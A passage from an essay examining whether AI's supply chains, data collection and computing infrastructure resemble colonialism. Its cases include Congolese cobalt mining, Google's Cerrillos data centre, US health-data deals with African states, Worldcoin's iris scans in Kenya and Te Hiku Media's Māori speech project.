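Outsiders take labour and, in the worst jobs, some of the worker's health. American companies use this labour for their own products, hiring it through contractors that are often also foreign. The terms are mostly one-sided, with low pay, secrecy and little security. AI companies and their investors gain most, but contractors, workers and the Kenyan state also gain something. Users of chatbots and social networks, including Kenyans, benefit as well, because workers view abusive material so that users see less of it.

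The hardest question is whether workers are free to refuse the work. Kenyans are not forced into it by a hut tax, as they were forced into wage labour under colonial rule, and the workers on the OpenAI project were upset to lose it. But leaving is difficult for a parent with no savings, and harder still for a migrant moderator who may have to leave the country if the job ends. Workers have more power when they act together. More than 150 moderators formed a union in 2023, and others have challenged one of the world's richest companies in court.

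Some of the workers use the language of colonialism themselves. At a Data Labelers Association meeting in Nairobi in February 2026, a speaker named Angela compared today's technology companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company. Her comparison fits the workers' low position in a business that outsiders control. However, the East Africa Company governed territory under a royal charter in the 1880s and 1890s, which no AI company does.

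Kenya can refuse bad terms, but it risks losing the work to another country. Meta's moderation contract has already moved once. In 2025 the Guardian reported that about 150 moderators were working for one of Meta's contractors in Accra, Ghana, and that some were preparing their own lawsuits. If Kenya, Ghana and their neighbours agreed on the same minimum standards, companies would gain much less by moving.

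## Congolese minerals and a Chilean data centre

Junior labellers on OpenAI's project in Nairobi took home at least $1.32 an hour. People who dig for cobalt by hand in the south-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo earn about a quarter of that, and the work can kill them, but their work is much harder to connect with AI. The connection is obvious in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, Chile, where Google has wanted to build a data centre since 2019. People there have argued mostly about water, and a famous figure in that argument was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

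### Children and forced labour in the cobalt mines

Two Congolese provinces produced 76% of the world's cobalt in 2024. Most Congolese cobalt comes from large industrial mines. Save the Children's *Opportunities for Businesses to Promote Child Rights in Cobalt Mining* estimates that small-scale or "artisanal" miners produce 15% to 30% of the country's output. These miners use hand tools and mostly work informally and illegally.

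*Blood Batteries*, a University of Nottingham report by Kara, is the most detailed recent survey of artisanal miners. Between November 2021 and November 2023, 20 field researchers questioned 1,431 miners at more than 100 sites. By the survey's criteria, 9.2% were child labourers and 36.8% were in forced labour. The miners earned an average of $3.28 for a day of about nine and a half hours, and women earned $1.84. None had a written contract. About 70% wanted to quit but could not, mainly because they had no other way to survive.

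Almost two-thirds reported a chronic health problem, such as a respiratory disease or a back injury. Tunnels and pit walls also collapse and bury people alive. The researchers tested water around the mining city of Kolwezi and found heavy metals at 10 to 930 times the World Health Organization's recommended maximum, so people who never go near a pit may be affected too.

The sample was not random, because local researchers and campaign groups helped choose the sites and may have steered the survey towards the worst ones. But some areas were too dangerous to visit, and the researchers interviewed children only with the consent of a parent or shelter staff, so they probably missed children working alone.

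Kara estimates that 273,000 to 314,000 people dig for cobalt this way. If 9.2% of them are children, that is roughly 25,000 to 29,000 children. Amnesty International's *Is my phone powered by child labour?* (2016) gave an earlier estimate of around 40,000 children working in southern Congo. The two estimates use different methods and possibly cover different mines, so the lower figure is not evidence that child labour has fallen.

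Two campaigners against these abuses, Umpula of the Congolese group Afrewatch and Dummett of Amnesty International, call the "blood cobalt" narrative inaccurate and exploitative, and warn that it could harm the small-scale miners who live from this trade. Amnesty says companies should not stop buying Congolese cobalt or switch entirely to industrial mines, where its researchers have found forced evictions and pollution. The survey supports this advice, since miners with no other income would be worse off if the buyers left.

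### Cobalt is not a rare earth

Leo XIV mentions children and rare earths in paragraph 173 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. China mines most of the world's rare earths. Cobalt is not a rare earth, but child labour is far better documented in cobalt mining than in the mining of any rare earth. The pope seems either to have named the wrong metal or to have used "rare earths" loosely, as people often do, for all the minerals in electronics. This doesn't affect his moral point, but anyone who wants to act on it has to know which mines to look at.

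A third mineral, tantalum, may connect Congo with AI more directly than cobalt does. Manufacturers use it in small components called capacitors, some of which go into servers. In April 2024 the M23 rebel group captured the eastern Congolese town of Rubaya, whose mines supply around 15% of the world's tantalum. United Nations experts later estimated that the rebels were collecting at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. Nobody seems to have a good figure for how much of this tantalum ends up in AI hardware.

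### How much of the cobalt goes into AI

According to the Cobalt Institute, an industry body, the world used about 220,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2024. Batteries took roughly three-quarters of it, and electric vehicles alone took more than two-fifths.

AI chips contain very little cobalt, because chipmakers use it only in extremely thin layers around some of the wiring. The main use in a data centre is probably in backup batteries. For a rough upper limit, suppose companies add 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in a year, each with ten minutes of backup power from batteries containing 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour. The batteries would hold 3.3 million kilowatt-hours and contain about 670 tonnes of cobalt, or 0.3% of world use. The true share is likely to be lower, since many data centres use lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate batteries, which need no cobalt.

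By comparison, the world buys around 1.2 billion smartphones a year. At ten grams each, they need 12,000 tonnes, about 18 times as much.

AI accounts for very little of the demand for cobalt, so the charge that it is built on Congolese child labour is very weak as far as cobalt is concerned. The charge is much stronger against makers of cars and phones, but some AI companies also sell phones and laptops. In 2019 the families of Congolese children who had been killed or injured in the mines sued Apple, Google's parent company, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla. An American appeals court dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the people who used forced labour.

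AI's share of copper demand is larger and growing. The mining company BHP estimated in 2024 that data centres accounted for less than 1% of copper demand and would account for 6% to 7% by 2050, though it has an interest in forecasting high demand. Congo is the world's second-largest copper producer, and its big industrial mines produce copper and cobalt together. AI companies may in future bear more responsibility for harm at these mines, where evictions and polluted water are a bigger problem than child labour.

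### How Google got its permit in Cerrillos

In July 2019 Chile's environmental regulator, the SEA, began assessing an application from Dataluna, a Google subsidiary, for a $200 million data centre. The company planned to cool its servers with groundwater from three wells on the site. The residents' group Mosacat read the 347-page application and found that the wells might draw 169 litres a second.

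In its later ruling, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court in Santiago, describes how officials handled the application:

- In August 2019 the national water authority asked for a fuller analysis, because the aquifer was already under restrictions. The SEA rejected a request for public participation because it came too late.
- On 31 January 2020 the water authority wrote that the company had not ruled out significant harm. It was worried about a projected fall of 60 centimetres in the water level.
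- On 4 February the SEA asked the authority to clarify its position.
- On 7 February the authority answered that the project would apparently make no difference to the aquifer, although it still called the company's information deficient.
- On 24 February the regional commission approved the project. According to La Tercera's *Google Chile*, it backed three projects worth $461 million in 50 minutes that day.

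The authority changed its mind because the company already held rights to pump water elsewhere in the aquifer and was moving them to Cerrillos. Nobody had paid the fee for leaving those rights unused since at least 2007, so somebody was presumably already using the water, and moving the pumps would not increase the total amount pumped. The argument is sensible, but the authority admitted that it had no field evidence to confirm it. It also expected water levels in neighbours' wells to fall.

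### The court case and Google's return

Residents and the municipality challenged the permit. In February 2022, while the case was pending, Google proposed cooling the servers with air instead, and the SEA decided the change needed no new assessment. The municipality and all the residents except Claudia Fuentes Lizama then withdrew their challenges. Google argued that she had no right to sue, partly because she had moved to another municipality.

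She won on the main point two years later. The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental rejected some of her complaints, including one about traffic, but held that the aquifer was so vulnerable that officials should have assessed the worst case, including the effects of climate change. It annulled part of the permit and suspended the rest until officials had made that assessment. Knobloch reports in *Potential environmental impact* that Google dropped the original project in September 2024 and said it would start again with air cooling.

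Google returned to Cerrillos in 2026 with plans for a new data centre. Mosacat and OLCA, a group that monitors environmental conflicts in Latin America, asked the SEA to require an environmental assessment with public participation, according to El Ciudadano's *OLCA und Mosacat fordern Umweltbewertung für Googles geplantes Rechenzentrum in Cerrillos* (2026). In October the SEA ruled that the project did not need one because the site's 44 diesel engines are only for backup, as OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) reports.

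The two groups took their complaints to a regional council committee in November. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that they warned of noise, local heating and diesel leaking into the aquifer, and asked the regional government to pay for an independent study. OLCA's director, Lucio Cuenca, said that a rule change in February 2026 had removed data centres from the environmental assessment system. Chile has 36 data centres in operation and 34 planned (Belaich, *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, 2026), so the change matters well beyond Cerrillos.

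### The error in *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that the Cerrillos data centre could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the area's entire population of about 88,000.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, noticed that this could not be right. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, he divides the book's figure for water consumption by the town's population and finds that each resident would have been using about 0.2 litres a day for all uses, when adults need several times that just to drink.

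Hao checked with her Chilean collaborator and found the cause. A government document gave the town's water use in litres when the numbers were really in cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres. Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December, took full responsibility and thanked Masley. The corrected sum goes as follows:

1. A flow of 169 litres a second, multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day, is 14.6 million litres a day.
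2. Over 365 days, that comes to 5.33 billion litres.
3. The residents of Cerrillos used 5.10 million cubic metres in 2019, which is 5.10 billion litres.
4. Shared among 88,000 people, this is about 159 litres each per day, a normal amount for a city.
5. Dividing 5.33 billion by 5.10 billion gives 1.045.

At most, the data centre would have used 4.5% more water than all the residents combined, not a thousand times as much. The book now says the data centre "could use more water than the entire population".

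Masley also objected that 169 litres a second was an upper limit rather than a forecast. Google's data centres at The Dalles in Oregon had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it. On that basis, he expected the Cerrillos data centre to use around 3.8 million litres a day, and calculated that this would add 3% to demand on a municipal water system serving some 650,000 people. His annual figure of 1.77 billion litres was too high, because 3.8 million litres a day is about 1.39 billion a year, so the increase would be about 2.6%. The data centre would still use more than a quarter as much water as the people of Cerrillos did.

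Hao declined to reduce the figure. She argued that any particular discount would be speculation, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase for three data centres. "Could use" is fair wording for a ceiling, but giving both numbers would describe the project better. Google's existing operation in Chile used less water in 2023 than a single golf course, according to BNamericas' *Google's water consumption at Chile datacenters rose in 2023*.

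Both comparisons with household supply show how much water was involved, but they could also wrongly suggest that the data centre would have taken drinking water from the mains. The court's ruling describes raw groundwater from wells on Google's own site. The danger was to the aquifer, which also supplies many of the capital's people.

### What is left of the criticism

Masley thinks Hao's chapter isn't persuasive as a story about colonialism without the thousandfold figure. He thinks a country that accepts a data centre to gain a taxable industry is making a simple trade.

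In the residents' legal case, the judges relied on the condition of the aquifer, not on her figure. Her book came out more than a year after the ruling. Officials had restricted new pumping there in 2005, and in November 2019, three months before they approved the project, they banned new water rights because existing rights already exceeded the available supply. Central Chile had also been in drought for about a decade. Even a modest extra demand can matter in those conditions, and the company had not shown that its own would be harmless.

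The charge of secrecy is weaker in this case, because Mosacat found the water figure in the company's own public application. In Uruguay, the environment ministry treated the water use of a planned Google data centre as confidential, and the researcher Daniel Pena had to sue to get the figure. People in Cerrillos had the water figure but no formal part in the decision.

The correction does not weaken that complaint, and air cooling does not resolve it. Air cooling solves the water problem but usually needs more electricity, and residents may reasonably care about noise and diesel fumes as well. *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos* (García Domínguez, 2025) studies Mosacat and a similar movement in nearby Quilicura from a decolonial perspective, including the effects of noise and energy use. One can share the residents' complaint without accepting that theory, since people near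 a planned motorway or prison often want the same say.

### Why Argentina wants data centres

*Los «cerebros» de la IA* (Ferrada, 2026) reports that Chile's data-centre industry lists the country's attractions as good connections, skilled staff and plenty of energy. Argentina's government has gone much further to attract investors. Under a 2024 law, projects worth more than $200 million can pay a lower corporate tax rate, get a guarantee that their tax terms will not get worse for 30 years, and take disputes to international arbitration. In October 2025, OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion.

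President Javier Milei's government has understandable reasons to want data centres. Argentina is chronically short of dollars and owes the International Monetary Fund more than any other country. Patagonia has gas, wind, a cold climate and empty land, and the country has well-trained engineers. A data centre lets Argentina sell energy abroad in the form of computing, without a pipeline.

An elected government chose these terms, so this is not colonial rule. But a 30-year guarantee binds about seven future presidents, and a country that badly needs dollars is not in a strong position to bargain. El Mostrador's *Data centers Chile-Argentina* (2026), an opinion column, argues that the two countries should compete by offering clear rules and reliable information instead of land without scrutiny. This sounds right, although a company choosing between several sites may prefer one with less scrutiny.

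### The five questions in Congo and Cerrillos

| Question | Cobalt from Congo | Data centre in Cerrillos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do outsiders take? | Metal, and often the miners' health | Land and electricity; in the first plan, also groundwater |
| Who takes it? | Mainly Chinese and Swiss mining companies, for makers of cars and electronics | Google, for its own services |
| On what terms? | For artisanal miners, about $3.28 a day and no contract | Under Chilean law, but without an environmental assessment of the new plan |
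| Who gains? | Mining companies, manufacturers and their customers, and the Congolese state | Google and its users, including Chileans, and the Chilean state through taxes |
| Can those affected refuse? | Miners hardly can; the state can to some extent | Residents stopped the first plan in court but have less power over the second |

The comparison with colonialism has the most history behind it in Congo. A Belgian company, Union Minière, mined this region under colonial rule, and Belgium backed the province's attempt to secede when Congo became independent in 1960. The state now has more power than it did then, and can move the world cobalt market. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price more than doubled within the year. The miners may still see little of the money. Kara blames corruption in the Congolese government as well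 as foreign companies.

What happened in Cerrillos was very unlike colonial rule, because Chilean officials made the decisions, a Chilean court overturned one of them, and one of the world's richest companies had to redesign its project. Cuenca's account of the February 2026 rule change is more worrying, because if it is correct, people elsewhere in Chile can no longer do what Fuentes Lizama did. If technology companies obtained the change by threatening to invest elsewhere, it would resemble the allegations about Kenya's outsourcing bill. Mosacat and OLCA have not shown that companies made such threats, and the government may simply have wanted the investment.

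## African health records, iris scans and Māori speech recordings

In paragraph 178 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes mainly about health data. Since December 2025 the United States has signed health agreements with more than 30 countries, and in Africa it has made access to health data a condition of the aid. These agreements are probably the closest match to what Leo XIV describes, although a government, not an AI company, is asking for the data. World, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, paid Kenyans for iris scans until the authorities stopped it. In New Zealand, a broadcaster owned by Māori tribes collected speech recordings from its own community, used them to build software and kept control of both.

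### What Kenya agreed to share

The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and then announced a new approach to health aid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aid would now be given "in a way that directly benefits the American people", as Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026) report in *"Digital Colonialism"*, a ProPublica investigation.

Kenya was the first country to sign, on 4 December 2025. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by 109 billion shillings, or about $850 million, according to Kamau (2026), in *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect*. Kenya later published both the main agreement and the one on data, which KELIN's *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025) welcomes. These are the main terms on data:

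- Kenya provides data from the health programmes that the deal covers for seven years, two years longer than the American money lasts.
- It mostly shares totals, such as the number of positive malaria tests in a district, and keeps the release of records that identify a person to a minimum.
- It gives the United States logins to its systems "where appropriate", according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*.
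- If the United States reduces or cancels its funding, it may lose some of its access.
- Kenya remains the sole owner of the data and of all intellectual property, and Kenyan law prevails if the two sides disagree.

The United States also wanted samples of viruses and bacteria, which companies can use to develop vaccines. In its template, it asked for 25 years of sharing. Kenya says it did not sign an agreement on samples and will share data about them only if its regulators approve and the data relates to work the United States supports (Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*).

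Critics in Citizen Digital's *US-Kenya health deal* call this ownership without control, because Kenya has no way to audit or limit what the United States does with the data. Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) similarly warn in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* that the safeguards may not work while enforcement and remedies remain uncertain. The criticism seems fair, because a ministry that owns its data still cannot see what happens to a copy in Washington.

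Susan Burns, who headed the American embassy in Nairobi, replied that the two governments were "just putting on paper" policies they had followed for years (Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals*). This is partly true. The American HIV programme, PEPFAR, had long collected anonymised figures, but it used systems it had built, separate from government records. The new agreements give American officials access to the countries' own systems. In Uganda, they get direct, real-time access to nine systems for seven years, including the one that manages individual medical records.

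Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, says the United States would never accept such terms itself. thomaster points out in *America's new data doctrine* that the American government treats foreign access to Americans' bulk health data as a national security risk. Eight Democratic senators wrote to Rubio in August 2026 to object to the logins.

### Is the data for training AI?

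Lerner and Barry-Jester analysed nine of the agreements, along with the separate data agreements with Kenya and Uganda. The stated purposes are treating disease, responding to outbreaks and auditing the programmes; training AI is not among them. The reporters themselves raise AI as a reason a whole nation's health data could be very valuable to companies. The claim that the United States is taking African health records to train AI therefore goes beyond the evidence.

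It is less clear whether the agreements *permit* this. Privacy experts told Lerner and Barry-Jester that the terms are vague and lack the usual limits on how people can use shared data. Uganda must give access to American contractors as well as officials, and the Trump administration plans to involve private companies heavily in processing the data. A model that predicts where malaria will spread could reasonably count as treating disease, and it might save lives. A company training a commercial product on the data would be much harder to justify, but the agreements do not seem to clearly rule it out.

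Software that finds tuberculosis in chest X-rays has to be trained on individual X-rays rather than district totals. But totals are enough to forecast epidemics and the demand for drugs, and Leo XIV mentions both anticipating crises and guiding investment. Removing names from the data protects patients' privacy but leaves the "structural leverage" that worries him.

His word "pretext" fits these agreements badly, because the aid is real and the United States says openly that it wants something in return. The earlier American programmes saved an estimated 170,000 lives a year in Uganda alone. But the United States has been much less open about the terms. According to Human Rights Watch, the US government posted five of the agreements online in March 2026 and removed them within days (Kenya Star's *US: Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026)).

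### The court case and the countries that refused

Kenyans went to court within days of the signing. On 11 December, Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the parts of the deal that involved sharing health data. Eight days later Justice Mwita stopped the whole deal while the court considered a petition from Senator Okiya Omtatah (JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025)). Omtatah argues that the deal violates the right to privacy and that Parliament should have had a say. The government replies that it has a duty to provide the highest attainable standard of health and cannot afford to do so alone.

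The Court of Appeal let the deal go ahead temporarily in May 2026. On 13 October it suspended Mwita's order until it has heard the government's appeal. The government had said the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans, and the judges reasoned that some patients could die without treatment, "which is an irreversible consequence" (Capital FM's *CoA Clears Kenya-US Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026)). They did not decide whether the data terms are constitutional. The privacy case was still open in late November, when the American envoy Carla Benini said the data was anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026).

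Given that choice, the judges were probably right. Mwamuye's approach of blocking the data but not the medicine looks better still, but it might not have worked, because the United States had made its payments conditional on receiving the data. That condition comes from You, Gao and Xu (2026), in *World Insights*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They also describe three refusals:

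- Zimbabwe withdrew in February 2026, calling the terms "asymmetrical". Its government said the Americans wanted data and biological samples, but would not guarantee access to the resulting vaccines or share their own data on epidemics.
- Ghana refused in April. The agreement would have lasted five years, but Ghana would have had to share 25 years of health records, and ten American bodies could have used its data without asking for approval.
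- Zambia shelved its agreement in May, after the United States demanded that it sign a deal on critical minerals at the same time.

China's government has an obvious interest in publicising these disputes, but the refusals are not in doubt, since Lerner and Barry-Jester also report them. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) adds South Africa to the countries that rejected a deal or paused talks. It quotes Ayoade Alakija, a Nigerian health envoy, who calls the American plan "a recolonisation of our health system", though Nigeria still signed a deal.

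Zambia's case best supports her argument. According to a leaked State Department memo cited by Human Rights Watch, the United States would get what it wanted only by showing it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". A government that plans to withdraw medicine to get minerals is doing what critics mean by neocolonialism. Unlike a colony, Zambia could still refuse, but its patients bear the consequences. Lerner and Barry-Jester write that the loss of aid is already devastating in the countries that walked away.

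After the protests in Kenya, several governments negotiated shorter terms or extra protections, according to an analysis by the American advocacy group Public Citizen. Nigeria got the United States to promise help with priority access to any medical product that companies develop from Nigerian samples. Five other countries' agreements on samples put American needs ahead of their own.

The activist Nelson Amenya told Spillebeen for *Datakolonialisme* (2026) that many Kenyans stopped giving information to community health workers when they heard about the plans. Nobody seems to have measured this. If he is right, the deal has made Kenya's own health data worse, and an outbreak could spread further before anyone notices.

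### Payment for iris scans

World, called Worldcoin until 2024, aims to help people prove online that they are human. A ball-shaped device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and in return the person gets a digital identity and some cryptocurrency. In Kenya the tokens were worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50, a third of the basic monthly salary of the junior labellers who worked on OpenAI's project in Nairobi.

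The High Court's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), published by Kenya Law, describes the dispute over World's iris scans. In March 2022 Kenya's data protection regulator discovered that Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, was collecting sensitive data from Kenyans and sending it abroad. In June the regulator told the company to restrict this for 60 days or until it had shown a clear legal basis. The company said in July that it had stopped the scans, but in September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing Kenyans' data. The regulator ordered it to stop collecting data in May 2023. The government suspended World's operations that August, after a new enrolment drive.

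The company had described its early work to the regulator as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". This suggests that it was using scans to train its own recognition software, so World has a clearer link to AI training than the health agreements do. The software is a narrow tool for telling one eye from another, and nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI received any scans.

Five Kenyan legal and human rights groups took the company to court, and Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled largely in their favour on 5 May 2025. She found that the company had not properly assessed the risks to privacy, had not shown that it was allowed to send the scans abroad, and had not obtained valid consent. She gave it seven days to erase the data under the regulator's supervision. She also barred it from collecting more data in Kenya without a proper assessment, or by offering its cryptocurrency to obtain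 consent.

RegTech Africa reports that the regulator has since confirmed the deletion. According to Nation's *Worldcoin intrigues of data privacy*, the court also demanded a written public statement that somebody had supervised the deletion. The order covers the scans but not any software that the company had already improved with them, even though deleting a scan does not undo the changes it made to a model during training.

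### Is consent free if a poor person needs the money?

Aburili thought the tokens could be "an irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who knew little about their right to privacy, and wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". The regulator had said in 2023 that the payment "borders on inducement" (JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023)). An opinion piece in People Daily asks whether a struggling person who trades an iris scan for $56 is making a decision or just trying to survive.

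The company argued in court that people took part voluntarily and knew what they were doing. It also denied exchanging ordinary money for data, which is a poor defence if people joined because the tokens were worth $50. But the judge should have taken the argument about free choice more seriously. Someone who turned down the Orb was no worse off, and a ban on payment leaves poor people without the $50. If an attractive offer invalidated a poor person's consent, poor people could not validly accept a well-paid job either.

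In 2021 the American doctor Scott Halpern and his colleagues reported two randomised trials in which they offered patients different sums to join real studies. The researchers found no evidence that larger payments made people overlook the risks, or that the money mainly persuaded people with low incomes to join.

But those patients had received a proper explanation of the risks. In Kenya the disclosures were vague, and the Orb's operators often installed the app and accepted the terms for users, which does not count as the users' consent. The decision to be scanned is also permanent, since a person can't replace her irises the way she can replace a leaked password.

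The ruling is therefore more convincing about information than about money. The terms would still have to be fair, as Leo XIII argued about wages. Fair terms for an iris scan would include an explanation in a language the person speaks well, an easy way to have the scan deleted, and a price that reflects the scan's value to the company.

Need puts far more pressure on people in the health agreements than it did on people queuing for the Orb. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, told Lerner and Barry-Jester that a country which takes the American deal will be exploited, but "if you don't take it, you're going to die". Kenya's courts stopped World's offer, which people could easily refuse, and let the health deal continue. Both decisions make sense, because stopping World meant people lost a single payment while stopping the health deal could have led to deaths, but they leave the most desperate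 people with the least legal protection.

### How Te Hiku Media collected Māori speech

Te Hiku Media is a charity in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes (RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024)). It had decades of recordings, many of elderly native speakers, and wanted software to transcribe them. To train the software, it needed recordings with matching text.

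The station began by asking elders to come in and read phrases aloud. When this proved too slow, it invited everyone to take part. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The recordings totaled about 310 hours, an average of about seven minutes for each person who signed up. One woman recorded 4,000 phrases.

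Te Hiku trained its first speech recogniser with DeepSpeech, a free program from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser (Mahelona and Jones, 2020, in *Indigenous ASR*). Its system now reaches 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026).

Te Hiku also offered money, with $5,000 going to the group that submitted the most recordings (helentodd, 2022, *Chicken-and-egg problem*). So payment alone can't be what was wrong with the way World obtained consent. People in the Māori project knew who was asking and what the recordings were for, and they wanted the result themselves.

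Te Hiku shares its data and tools under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. A guardian looks after something for other people and does not own it. The licence has these main conditions:

- The people who contributed recordings keep ownership of them.
- Te Hiku may use the data only for the benefit of Māori.
- Nobody may use the tools for discrimination or surveillance (The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*).

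Te Hiku accepts similar limits when it borrows recordings from others. In 2024 Radio New Zealand gave it access to old broadcasts on condition that it made no money from them, reused them only as agreed, and let others review how well the tools handled dialects.

This resembles the "common or shared" data that Leo XIV asks for. An ordinary open licence would instead let any company use the recordings, and those with the most computing power would probably gain the most.

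### Can a community keep control of its language?

The licence binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku, and a community can't withdraw every broadcast and video its members have put online. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. By OpenAI's count, 1,381 of those hours were labelled as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku collected in its campaign.

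Te Hiku's control over its recordings still has value as long as they are better than what is online. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, says that foreign companies accept a much lower standard of Māori pronunciation and make their tools without proficient speakers (Scoop (2024)). A company that wanted to do better would have good reason to negotiate with Te Hiku. This advantage will shrink if models learn to handle small languages well from poor data. That would hurt Te Hiku's bargaining power more than it would hurt Māori speakers, who might get excellent free tools from abroad but would have no say in how those tools treat their language.

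Growth is also difficult. A few hundred hours of recorded speech are enough for a speech recogniser, but a general chatbot needs vastly more text than any small community has. Te Hiku had unusual advantages, including a large archive, tribes that people trust to make decisions, and public funding. Telkom University's article describes a newer project by the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan, who wants three tribes to be guardians of a Māori voice model. A New Zealand company has donated a year of web hosting and computing power. After that somebody has to pay, so the tribes might be unable to run the model even if they have complete control of it.

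African researchers have shown that speech, at least, can be collected on a larger scale. In 2025 the African Next Voices project announced about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, collected with money from the Gates Foundation. Lawyers in South Africa and Kenya have written the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for such collections. Its terms are more generous to users in developing countries than to users in rich ones, who have to give something back. The licence may suit widely spoken languages better than Te Hiku's approach does, because tens of millions of Swahili speakers have no tribal council that could approve each request. It has the same weakness against companies that copy what is online.

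### The five questions about data

| Question | US health agreements | World in Kenya | Te Hiku Media |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What do others take? | Health data and, in some countries, samples of viruses and bacteria | Scans of irises and faces | Recordings of Māori speech |
| Who takes it? | The US government and its contractors | A foreign company | A charity that belongs to Māori tribes |
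| On what terms? | Access in return for aid, with weak limits on use | About $50 in tokens, with consent that a court found invalid | Contributors keep ownership, and use must benefit Māori |
| Who gains? | Patients and the United States, and possibly companies later | The company, and people who got tokens | Māori speakers and learners |
| Can those affected refuse? | Governments can, but may lose the aid | Individuals could, and Kenya eventually did | Yes, but they cannot stop companies from copying what is online |

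Leo XIV wants people to be able to decide how their data is used, who uses it and who benefits. Te Hiku comes closest to this, although its tribes decide on behalf of members who may not all agree. World let each person decide but did not tell people enough to decide well. In Kenya's health deal, an elected government decided for everyone before the public had seen the terms. A president can legitimately make such agreements on patients' behalf, but only if Parliament and the courts can check them.

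The health agreements could meet much of the pope's demand if they included two of Radio New Zealand's conditions, that nobody profits from the data and that nobody reuses it beyond what both sides have agreed. The State Department says it shares only the kinds of anonymous data that health programmes have used for years. If it has no plans to let companies train commercial models on African records, it would give up very little by accepting those conditions.

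## Dependence on foreign AI, and what poorer countries gain from it

The dispute over Kenya's health records is about data leaving the country. Poorer countries also import AI, and Leo XIV warned in his August 2026 speech that this could make them more reliant on rich ones. Researchers have begun to measure this dependence, and a few controlled trials show what people in poorer countries gain from imported AI.

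### Where the computing power is and who owns it

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, examined how much AI computing power each country has on its territory, and the nationalities of the companies that own the data centres and of those that made the chips. They looked at nine cloud providers, which rent out computing power and together have about 70% of the world market.

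ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 132 hubs equipped for AI, of which 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. South Africa was the only African country with any, and Brazil was the only one in South America.

Ownership is even more concentrated. The New York Times reported in June 2025, from the same research, that American companies ran 87 of the hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Since only 26 hubs are in the United States, American companies must run at least 61 in other countries. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, which is also American.

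The count is only a rough measure, because one hub can hold far more chips than another. It also leaves out the private data centres where companies train many of their largest models. An earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, separated countries with chips powerful enough for training from those whose chips are mainly good for running finished models, and found that most countries had neither kind.

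This gap will probably grow. Five American companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. The total is more than six times Kenya's yearly output of roughly $130 billion. Not all of the spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets.

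Four of the five companies invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If they have built too much, computing power could become very cheap for everyone, as internet capacity did after telecoms companies laid too much cable in the 1990s. Otherwise customers, including those in countries without their own data centres, will have to pay for all of this investment.

### How many people use AI

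Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in each period, in the Global North (mostly rich countries) and the Global South (mostly poorer ones). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, and the rest from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

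| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
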